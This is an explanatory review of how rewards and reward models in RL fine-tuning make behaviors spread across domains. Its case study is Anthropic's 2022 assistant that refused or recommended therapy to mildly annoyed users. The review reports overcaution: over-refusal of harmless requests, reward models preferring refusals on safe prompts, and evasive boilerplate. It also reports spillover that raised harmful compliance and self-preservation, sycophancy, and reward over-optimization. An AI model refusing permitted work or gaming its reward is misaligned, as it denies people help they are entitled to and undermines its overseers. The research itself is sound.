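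A KL penalty brought the model back towards the ideal optimum. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, a penalty with β = 0.3 reduced the change in the wrong share from −0.104 to zero. The penalty also removed a useful effect of sharing weights, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

In plain gradient descent without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a little over three is equivalent to raising the learning rate from 0.3 to 1. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, raising the learning rate by that much turned a fall of 0.077 into a rise of 0.153. Larger rewards can therefore change the result of training as well as its speed. But a higher learning rate is equivalent to scaling every prompt's rewards equally, so this does not test a mismatch in reward scale between domains.

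### What the formula implies for offset and scale

The implications below are derived mathematically rather than shown by experiment. Li and colleagues used only rewards of 0 and 1. The formula holds for exact gradient flow, an idealization with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise.

Adding a constant to every reward in a domain doesn't change the expected update, because a constant has no covariance with anything. It can still affect training on sampled responses, and not only by adding noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that two baselines can reduce noise equally and still lead to very different training. One reason is "committal" behavior, in which a policy settles on whatever it happened to sample early. If all rewards are positive and nothing is subtracted, every sampled response becomes more likely to be sampled again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*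 (2023) cites observations that a baseline reduces this behavior, and that this may matter more than the reduction in noise. A badly corrected offset could therefore entrench whichever habit happened to be sampled more often early in training.

Multiplying a domain's rewards by k multiplies its covariances, and therefore its push on every other domain, by k. Suppose chat and code have equally many prompts, and a style's reward is 5 above average in chat but 1 below average in code. If the style is equally likely everywhere and all prompts are equally coupled, the net push is 5 − 1 = +4 on every prompt. Training then makes the style more common even in code, where it lowers reward. Dividing each domain's rewards by its own scale turns the contributions into +1 and −1, which cancel.

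This link between reward scale and spread depends on how strongly the domains are coupled. Suppose the similarity is 1 within a domain and c between domains. The push on the style in code is 5c − 1 before the scales are equalized and c − 1 afterwards. If c is 0.5, equalizing changes the push from +1.5 to −0.5 and stops the spread. If c is 0.1, the push is negative either way, so the style would not spread even with unequal scales.

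How often the style occurs also matters, because training can penalize only what the model produces. Suppose the style appears in 10 percent of chat replies but only 0.1 percent of programs, and c is 0.1. The push on the style in code is then 0.1 × 0.10 × 5 − 0.001 = +0.049. Equalizing the scales lowers it to +0.009, which is still positive, so normalization would reduce the spread here without preventing it. If the rate in chat stayed at 10 percent, the opposing pushes would balance once the style reached 5 percent of programs with unequal scales, or 1 percent with equal ones.

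If the scorer for code doesn't measure the style, the code rewards do nothing to reduce it. A test suite, for example, gives a program the same score whether or not its comments mention goblins. Any positive coupling to chat then makes the style more common in code, and equalizing the reward scales only slows the spread.

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, found an extreme version of this problem in a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters, that covers English and eight Indian languages. When they trained it only on Indic prompts and rewarded Indic script, it also began to answer English prompts in Indic script. They therefore kept English prompts in the final mixture, at 9.9 percent. No prompt in the Indic-only training had discouraged Indic script, so rescaling the reward would not have taught the model to avoid it on English prompts.

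Algorithms that rescale rewards can weaken or remove the effect of reward scale. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor k. Raj and colleagues used a variant that never divides by less than about 0.05, to avoid inflating tiny differences. In their Indic-language instruction-following task, 39 percent of the groups with any difference in reward had a standard deviation below that floor. For those groups, multiplying the rewards by k would still change the size of the update.

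### Which behaviors spread together

In the formula, spread depends on gradient similarity, which is hard to guess from a description of the behavior. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover among 24 traits, including sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking. They raised one trait at a time in three language models, then scored the other traits. To raise a trait, they used system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO with another model's score for the trait as the reward.

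The other traits shifted on average about a quarter as much as the target trait (median ratio 0.27). Runs that changed the target trait more also tended to change the other traits more, with a correlation of 0.45. This is consistent with stronger training pressure on one trait having larger effects on others, but the runs differed in trait, method and model, and none isolated the effect of reward scale.

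Surprisingly, supervised fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. GRPO's pattern of spillover differed from that of supervised fine-tuning (a correlation of only 0.42). The best predictor of GRPO's spillover in one model was its spillover in the other models (a correlation of 0.63).

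Spillover was also more symmetric under GRPO. The effect of trait A on trait B correlated with the reverse effect at 0.56, compared with 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning. The drift formula may explain why, although Hunter and colleagues did not test this. When training follows the gradient of A's average score, the initial change in B is the dot product of the two traits' gradients, which is the same in either order. Supervised fine-tuning follows the likelihood of its example answers, so it doesn't have this symmetry.

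Skills do not always transfer equally in both directions, however. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Training with a checker brought much smaller gains on open-ended tasks.

Some of the spillover had little to do with the target trait. Under supervised fine-tuning, the average effect of training on other traits correlated at 0.58 with a run's spillover. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the three models, tended to drift back towards how it behaved before its developers trained it to be an assistant. To show that a particular reward spread a behavior, researchers therefore need a comparison run that rewards something else, as well as counts of the behavior before and after training. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once,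 so individual connections are less certain than the overall pattern.

### A hidden trait in a few percent of the reward

A behavior can spread even if it accounts for very little of the reward. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was another copy of the same model, which a system prompt or fine-tuning had given a preference for one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to the text. Rules kept the animals' names out of the lists, and the trained model never saw anything the judge wrote.

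Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 steps of GRPO, they compared the two models' preferences on questions about animals. They established transfer in 18 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7 percent, and the models' actual answers rarely changed. With judges that favored rude or harsh behavior, one of the two models also came to describe its own manner as ruder or harsher during training.

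To find out what carried the preference, the researchers split the reward into a part that both judges shared and a part on which they differed. The second part made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, but removing it eliminated the transfer in both combinations tested. The transfer score fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in the first and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the second, although the models still changed about as much overall.

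Small differences in reward can therefore spread a trait if they consistently favor responses whose gradients also promote it. Kim and Choi express this by multiplying each response's advantage by a measure of gradient similarity and summing over responses, much like the drift formula. When they used judges built on other models, the scores still reflected the animal preference but favored different responses, and no single combination showed clear transfer.

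The researchers also doubled the part of the reward that carried the trait. Because that part was small, dividing by the group's standard deviation would have canceled little of the increase, so the formula predicts nearly twice the push on the first step. After 80 steps, transfer had risen from 0.073 to 0.118 in one combination and fallen from 0.089 to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. These results don't support a link between reward scale and transfer, though with only eight pairs of runs per condition, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

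A further test replaced each group's scores with fixed ranks, so that only the order of the responses mattered. Transfer did not detectably change. All these runs normalized rewards within each prompt's group, which removes differences in scale between domains, but the trait still spread.

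## Reward models whose scores depend on the kind of prompt

In the multiplication experiments, a fixed rule set every reward, but chat models usually get their rewards from a reward model. The standard way of training a reward model can unintentionally give some domains higher scores, or wider gaps between scores, than others.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

Engineers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It assumes that a person who sees two responses to prompt x prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

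P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, write the loss to minimize as

loss = − average over labeled pairs of log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

When a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt x are subtracted, any constant c(x) added to both scores cancels. Comparisons between such responses therefore don't determine the offset between chat and code scores. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

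Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons and argues that they can even improve label quality. But annotators would then have to compare responses to unrelated tasks, such as a good condolence letter and a mediocre sorting function, and decide which is better.

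The offset a reward model adds to its scores on a given prompt turns out not to be arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to score the responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. They pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. The kept responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separately generated responses. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept set by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the offsets evidently contained information about which prompts had received better answers.

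Subtracting each prompt's mean score has no downside in reinforcement learning, because the policy can't choose its prompts. When a developer uses the scores to choose fine-tuning data, the subtraction keeps a high-scoring domain from crowding out the others, but it can also let in worse responses.

The usual benchmarks for reward models compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't detect scores that depend on the kind of prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 against 75.3 percent), but the responses they selected from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

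Differences in quality between domains may be too small to justify large reward offsets. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), average user satisfaction ranged only from 2.42 for troubleshooting to 2.77 for brainstorming, while the standard deviation within each category was above 1. A reward model that scored these categories far apart would not reflect user satisfaction.

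### Why consistent labels widen the gaps

Unlike the offset, the gap between two responses to the same prompt does have a best-fitting value. Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefer response A to response B, and let Δ be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when σ(Δ) = p. Solving for Δ gives the log-odds of agreement:

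Δ = log(p / (1 − p))

For the agreement rates of 95 and 60 percent in the earlier example, the gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. The first gap is about seven times the second only because its labels are more consistent. With perfect agreement, no finite gap fits best, and the scores keep moving apart as long as training continues. Labels from running a program's tests can approach perfect agreement, but labels for humor or tone rarely will.

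If two responses start out equally likely, the optimal policy under a KL penalty favors the higher-scoring one by odds of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the penalty coefficient. When β is 1, these odds match the annotators' own, 19 to 1 in the first domain and 1.5 to 1 in the second. When β is 0.1, they become about 6 trillion to 1 and 58 to 1. Unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, inconsistent labels in one domain can be enough for another domain to dominate the updates.

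The gap between the scores of good and bad responses also differs between reward models, which matters if a developer uses different reward models for different domains. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Among the four newer models, the average gap on the same benchmark ranged from 2.8 to 20.2.

### Measurements on real prompts

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how reward scores vary between prompts. They took 10 random prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogue, sampled 100 responses to each, and plotted each response's score against its rank. By their definition, a perfectly calibrated reward model would give a response that beats 80 percent of the others a score of 0.8, whatever the prompt. For most prompts, the scores were far from calibrated, and how far depended on the prompt. The same score could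 therefore mean an excellent answer to one prompt and a mediocre answer to another. However, ten prompts from one dataset can't show whether scores differ systematically between code and chat.

Zhu and colleagues do report a figure for each category of prompt, but it measures something other than an offset. They noticed that reward models overvalued the responses of certain language models, in particular a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had itself gone through preference training. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. If P is Gemma's expected win rate, according to the two models' ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena, and P̂ is its win rate according to the reward model, the mismatch degree is

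|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

A value of 0 means that the reward model agrees with human voters about how often Gemma should win.

| Category of prompt | Mismatch degree |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0.322 |
| Instruction following | 0.411 |
| Creative writing | 0.538 |
| Code generation | 0.736 |
| Other | 0.875 |
| Factual questions | 0.894 |

Both models answered the same prompts, so any offset that a prompt adds to both scores cancels. The table shows that something in Gemma's style distorted the comparison, much more on factual questions than on mathematics. Some of the variation may be real, because Gemma might be better at some kinds of task, which a single overall rating for each model can't reflect.

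Part of that manner was formatting. In the pairs the reward model labeled, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones, and bold text appeared about 1.25 times as often.

### A bonus that no baseline removes

A preference for emojis is a different fault from an offset, and it has a different effect on the policy. Suppose the score is the sum of three terms:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + w · f(y)

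Here q is the real quality of the response, c is the offset for the prompt, f measures some feature such as length or warmth, and w is the bonus for it. Subtracting the prompt's mean score gives

(q − mean q) + w · (f − mean f)

Removing the offset leaves the warmth bonus unchanged, so a reward model that learned w from chat and applies it to code still rewards the policy for warmth in both domains.

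The warmth bonus does the most harm where annotators disagree, because the quality gaps between responses are smaller there. A 1-point bonus can overturn a gap of 0.41 but not one of 2.94. Dividing the bonus and the gap by the same number still leaves the warmer, worse response ahead when the gap is 0.41.

Length is the feature researchers have studied longest. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on web questions, technical questions and dialogue. Within groups of eight responses, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for web questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogue. The human and automatic labels had favored the longer response only 56 to 63 percent of the time, so the reward models had amplified a mild preference for length. Training with PPO then raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens on web questions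 and from 59 to 94 in dialogue. Policies trained on a reward for length alone beat the starting model in 56 to 64 percent of simulated comparisons, compared with 58 to 63 percent for policies trained on the full reward models.

Newer reward models are often biased against long answers rather than toward them. Fein and colleagues took a set of grade-school math problems and prepared three solutions to each: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length, and a correct one more than twice as long. An older model built on DeBERTa preferred the correct solution to the wrong one 49.5 percent of the time when the correct one was concise and 83.7 percent when it was verbose. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the correct solution 81.2 percent of the time when it was concise and 56.2 percent when it was verbose. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove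 a preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected.

The audit also tested hedging by comparing a plain wrong answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible reward model would prefer the hedged version, since the answer is wrong. The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model did.

| Reward model | Grade-school math | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Factual questions (PlausibleQA) | Mixed tasks (BigBench) |
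|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

With one exception, the reward models penalized hedging everywhere, so they would reward a policy for sounding certain in every domain. But the strength of the penalty depended heavily on the kind of question, which means the bonus w is itself a function of the domain. The strength of the models' bias toward certain answer positions in a multiple-choice list also depended heavily on the kind of question. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 17.2 points on math and 1.4 points on academic subjects.

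### Scoring one domain's style on another domain's prompts

If chat replies are usually warm and code reviews are usually plain, high scores for chat could come from an offset for chat prompts or from a bonus for warmth. Ordinary data can't separate these explanations because it contains few plain chat replies or warm code reviews. A developer can write the missing versions with the same content and score all four combinations of task and tone. The invented numbers below show the possible patterns.

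| Response | Offset for chat | Warmth bonus everywhere | Warmth bonus only in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, plain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, warm | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Code, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, warm | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A baseline that tracks the prompt can correct an offset in scores between kinds of prompt, but a warmth bonus on every prompt requires a better reward model. If warmth is rewarded only in chat but still appears in code after training, it must have spread by another route, such as shared weights or reused outputs. A reward model could reward warmth only in chat by first classifying the prompt, which Anthropic suspected its own preference models of doing in 2022.

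Two existing studies come close to this test, but neither took a style that raises scores in chat and scored it on code. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses under their original prompts, a generic instruction, paraphrases and the wrong prompts. This measures how much a score depends on the match between prompt and response. Because it pairs whole responses with different prompts, a drop in score could reflect irrelevance rather than style. Fein and colleagues' hedging experiment isolates a style and applies it to four sets of questions, but all four ask for short, checkable answers.

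Singhal and colleagues instead trained the reward model on mismatched responses, labeling an answer to a different prompt as worse than even a rejected answer to the right one. This was meant to make relevance count for more than style. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Each comparison still involves only one prompt, so the offset remains undetermined.

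### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers can also adjust the scores without changing the reward model. Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. The result lies between 0 and 1. Adding 8 to all the scores for a prompt or multiplying them by 10 doesn't change it, so the method removes differences in both offset and scale. With 100 reference responses per prompt, there is a 95 percent probability that the estimate is within about 0.14 of the true share for every response.

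PPO with these adjusted rewards did about as well as GRPO, which corrects rewards using fresh samples during training. Meta has also used calibrated rewards. But ranking preserves the reward model's ordering of answers, so if warm answers outscore better plain ones before the adjustment, they still do afterwards.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, try to remove the bonus itself. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on a measurable feature, such as length. To estimate the bias for a response, their method fits a line through the scores of the responses closest to it in length, often a third of the dataset, giving more weight to closer responses and less to outliers. It then subtracts the line's value at that length from the response's score. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

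Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The method, combined with a small fixed penalty on length, raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.11 points on average. The researchers also trained policies on the corrected preferences, using two language models and two reward models. In all four combinations, responses became shorter and the length-adjusted win rate rose by about 7 to 10 points.

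The method assumes that longer responses are no better on average, which can fail for particular kinds of prompt. Huang and colleagues give the example of prompts that ask for conciseness. They add a parameter to adjust the strength of the correction, but a single setting can't suit both a domain where extra length is padding and one where it makes the response more thorough.

Mixing domains can also make the method treat an offset between domains as a length bias. Suppose every chat reply scores 7 and every program scores 1, whatever their length. If a quarter of 100-word responses and three quarters of 300-word responses are chat, the average score is 2.5 at 100 words and 5.5 at 300. The method would then subtract 3 points more from a 300-word response than from a 100-word one. The original offset was harmless, because a baseline would have removed it, but this correction penalizes longer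 answers within every prompt.

Fein and colleagues found evidence of this kind of error when they scored 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and score was 0.316 when they pooled the responses from all the prompts, but only 0.10 within prompts. Huang and colleagues' method cut the pooled figure to 0.037 but slightly raised the figure within prompts, to 0.116. One reward model went from a weak preference for long answers (0.088) to a stronger one for short answers (−0.228). A developer who checked the pooled figure would have thought the problem solved, but only the correlation within prompts affects a policy trained with per-prompt baselines. Measuring both score and length relative to the prompt's averages before fitting the curve should avoid this error.

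Fein and colleagues' own method edits the reward model's internal activations. They average the final activations over verbose answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from every activation before the model computes a score. This cut the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, and the reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed.

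The same technique failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. On math questions, removing the direction for agreement raised the rate at which the Allen Institute model endorsed users' wrong suggestions from 75.6 to 88.7 percent. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of users' correct suggestions fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent. Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, and the network does not represent useful and harmful agreement separately enough for a simple subtraction to remove only one. Warmth and playfulness may be just as hard to remove, since users sometimes want them.

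## Anthropic's 2022 assistant that kept recommending therapy

Researchers at Anthropic trained assistants to be both helpful and harmless, and found that the assistants recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), reports that many of these assistants gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, which made them much less useful.

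The training data came from two kinds of conversation. In helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful of two replies. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic trained a single reward model, which it called a preference model, on both sets of choices and used its score as the reward on both kinds of prompt.

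### Harmlessness scores that outran the data

To find the cause, Bai and colleagues split the preference model's scores by type of prompt. They plotted the scores of the replies in the human comparison data, then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy and periodically scored its replies to held-out prompts. The policy's average score reached the upper tail of the red-team data on red-team prompts but stayed well within the range of the helpfulness data on helpfulness prompts. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

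Comparing the policy with data from the same domain was sound, because any constant offset between the two kinds of prompt cancels. But the comparison shows only that the policy improved more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, and the researchers argued for their explanation without measuring it. They think a reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-team prompt, so the policy only has to learn to recognize harmful requests. Being helpful is harder because no stock reply works for every task.

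The labeling method made this worse. In red-teaming conversations, workers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. After the first turn, the data contained little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request. The comparisons taught the model what to avoid, and it could avoid all of it by flatly refusing. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. More data of the same kind would not have produced one, because if a refusal already counts as the least harmful reply, the policy has nothing left to improve. They planned to have workers choose the best reply instead, although some workers in early trials had found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful response.

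### Adding helpfulness prompts

The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. A domain's share of the prompts affects the expected update in much the same way as its reward scale. If the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards by domain, going from equal shares to three helpfulness prompts per red-team prompt shifts the balance as much as tripling the helpfulness rewards would. The fix's partial success is therefore indirect evidence that the balance between domains affected the habit of recommending therapy. The evidence is weak because the researchers did not publish a controlled comparison or count therapy recommendations before and after. Extra prompts also give the policy more varied practice, which larger rewards would not.

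The fix seems to have had a downside. In a later run, the researchers measured how often the policy gave the better of two replies a higher probability. This accuracy did not appear to improve on the harmlessness comparisons during training, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. The final model also still avoided some questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on beauty.

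### Changing the mixture and the loss weight

Bai and colleagues also tested how helpfulness and harmlessness interact in preference models. They trained each model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on harmlessness data tends to prefer the less helpful reply to an ordinary request. Uneven mixtures hurt the larger models' performance less.

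In a second test, the researchers kept all the data and multiplied the harmlessness loss by a factor λ:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5 percent in the largest (52 billion). A λ of 2 or 3 gave better average accuracy than 1, probably because the helpfulness comparisons outnumbered the others by about two to one.

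Multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies its gradient by 10, so this experiment measures how the scale of one domain's training signal affects another domain. However, it tested the preference model rather than the policy, and it measured accuracy rather than the spread of a habit. The results still suggest that large models can keep the two domains separate even when the weights are very unequal.

The researchers suggest that a preference model may first classify a prompt as reasonable or harmful, then score replies to each kind by a different standard. Larger models may be better at this classification. If preference models work this way, the assistant's habit of recommending therapy could have arisen because the preference model misclassified mild complaints as red-team prompts and scored cautious replies too highly.

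### Reward models that prefer refusals to safe requests

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, reused the data Anthropic released from this project. They trained 54 small reward models, one for each combination of six language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, three choices of training data and three random seeds. One of their tests uses XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe requests with alarming words. On a safe request, a reward model is correct if it scores an answer above a refusal.

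| Training data | Correctly prefers refusal on unsafe prompts (%) | Correctly prefers an answer on safe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 |

The reward models trained on both kinds of data still gave a refusal the higher score on more than a third of the safe prompts. A policy trained on their scores would get more reward by refusing those prompts, and no baseline or per-domain normalization would change that.

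Tanwar and Atanasova looked for where the conflict arises by identifying the 10 percent of neurons most active on each kind of data. The sets from the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models overlapped by about 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the models trained on both aims lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

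The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-aim model into the mixed one. They scored each pair of interventions +1 if both moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, against +0.375 for random neurons, so the two aims seem to compete for the same neurons there. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.039, which is little evidence of conflict.

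The effect of training on both aims may also depend on model size. In the SmolLM2 family, models trained on both aims had a validation accuracy about 6 points below the single-aim average at 135 million parameters, but only 1 point below at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 showed no such trend. Training on both aims also pulled the reward scores closer to zero. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their preference models trained on both datasets were slightly underconfident. Combining domains in one reward model can therefore change the scale of the rewards as well as their accuracy.

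### Easy rewards, large rewards or a faulty reward model

The 2022 evidence most directly supports the view that reward for harmlessness was easier to earn. This explains why the policy quickly learned stock cautious replies to red-team prompts, but not why it gave the same replies to people who were merely annoyed. Because the policy used the same weights for both kinds of prompt, training on red-team prompts could have made cautious replies more likely on ordinary ones too. For example, if training raised the probability of a cautious reply to red-team prompts from 10 to 99 percent, an increase of 6.8 in log-odds, and 30 percent of that increase carried over to ordinary prompts, a cautious reply that used to appear in 1 percent of ordinary conversations would appear in about 7 percent.

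The size of the reward doesn't affect this calculation. With a reward gap ten times as wide, the policy would reach 99 percent about ten times as fast, but the same amount of caution would have carried over by then. Scale matters when helpfulness training counteracts the spread, because a faster rise leaves less time for that training to work. Once nearly every reply to a red-team prompt is cautious, those prompts have little further effect, so continued helpfulness training could undo the spread. That would fit the researchers' view that helpfulness was under-optimized.

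Nobody tested whether the harmlessness rewards were also larger in scale. Wider reward gaps on red-team prompts could have pushed the policy into the upper tail of the data, as could rewards that were easy to earn. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so it would hardly have limited this shift. Any effect of scale must therefore have come from the path training took.

The preference model may also have rewarded caution on ordinary prompts, as the small reward models in the 2026 study did on safe requests that contained alarming words. But if it had rewarded therapy recommendations on most ordinary complaints, adding helpfulness prompts should have strengthened the habit, and the researchers found that adding them reduced it. The preference model was also far larger than the 2026 models, so it may not have behaved like them. Bai and colleagues do not report testing this directly by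 adding a therapy recommendation to good replies to mild complaints and scoring them again.

Easy rewards combined with shared weights therefore seem to be the best explanation, though errors in the preference model may have contributed. The case is good evidence that training progressed further in one domain than in others, and plausible evidence that this domain's style spread. It provides little evidence on whether larger rewards cause more spread.

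### Boilerplate on red-team prompts

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried to remove the evasiveness by changing what the harmlessness labels rewarded. The earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blamed the evasiveness on the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels, which had favored evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced those labels with the judgments of a language model that compared replies using written principles, but people still provided the helpfulness labels.

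The new assistant was almost never evasive, but with too much training it added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most red-team prompts. The harmlessness reward was meant to apply to those prompts, so this is over-optimization within a domain and not evidence of spread, although it resembles the therapy habit.

Bai and colleagues came close to testing the effect of reward scale when they limited the language model's label probabilities. In some runs, the model reasoned in writing before it chose a reply, which left these probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. Limiting them to between 20 and 80 percent gave slightly better results, and limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent improved the results further. Without any limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

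Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label probability of 99 percent corresponds to a best-fitting reward gap of 4.6, while 80 percent corresponds to 1.4 and 60 percent to 0.4. The limits therefore shrank the harmlessness gaps and left the helpfulness labels unchanged. They also erased the difference between fairly confident and very confident judgments, so they changed more than the reward scale. The researchers judged the improvement qualitatively and did not report whether the limits affected replies to ordinary requests.

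The new labels also do not fully explain why the assistant was less evasive. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful replies, then used the revisions for supervised fine-tuning. These revisions were rarely evasive, so the policy had already learned from better examples when reinforcement learning began.

### Over-refusal in recent models

Developers now routinely measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic reports very low rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones persists in some areas. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused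 malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Refusal rates can be very high in specialized fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of benign requests and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 percent. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1 percent of all prompts, including the riskier ones. One alternative framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6 to 86.7 percent.

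A high refusal rate does not show that caution spread between domains during training. Developers may have chosen to accept more false alarms in biology, and some refusals come from separate classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1, so it expects them to keep blocking some benign uses. Changing the model's rewards would not affect those blocks.

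Recent models also seem more selective about recommending professional help. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots about therapy for 19 situations, from schizophrenia to everyday stress. The chatbots advised seeing a professional in 61.8 percent of replies about stress below the level of a disorder, and in 75.9 to 93.0 percent of replies about the other situations. Because the questions were about therapy, even the lowest figure doesn't show that the old habit survives. However, *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that many refusals in mental health conversations still end with generic advice to seek professional help. One mental health professional in that study thought that just giving a crisis number could make people feel that the AI was hanging up on them.

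In real crises, models now more often offer too little help than too much. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on conversations about suicide, self-harm and other acute distress. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one step clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Penalizing all recommendations of professional help could make this failure worse.

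## Separate reward models and reward heads for separate tasks

Anthropic's 2022 assistant learned from a single preference model that scored replies to both ordinary and harmful requests. One remedy is to give each kind of task its own scorer, either a separate network or a separate output, called a head, on a shared network. A preference for caution learned from harmful requests then need not raise the scores of cautious replies to harmless ones.

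### Llama 2's two reward models

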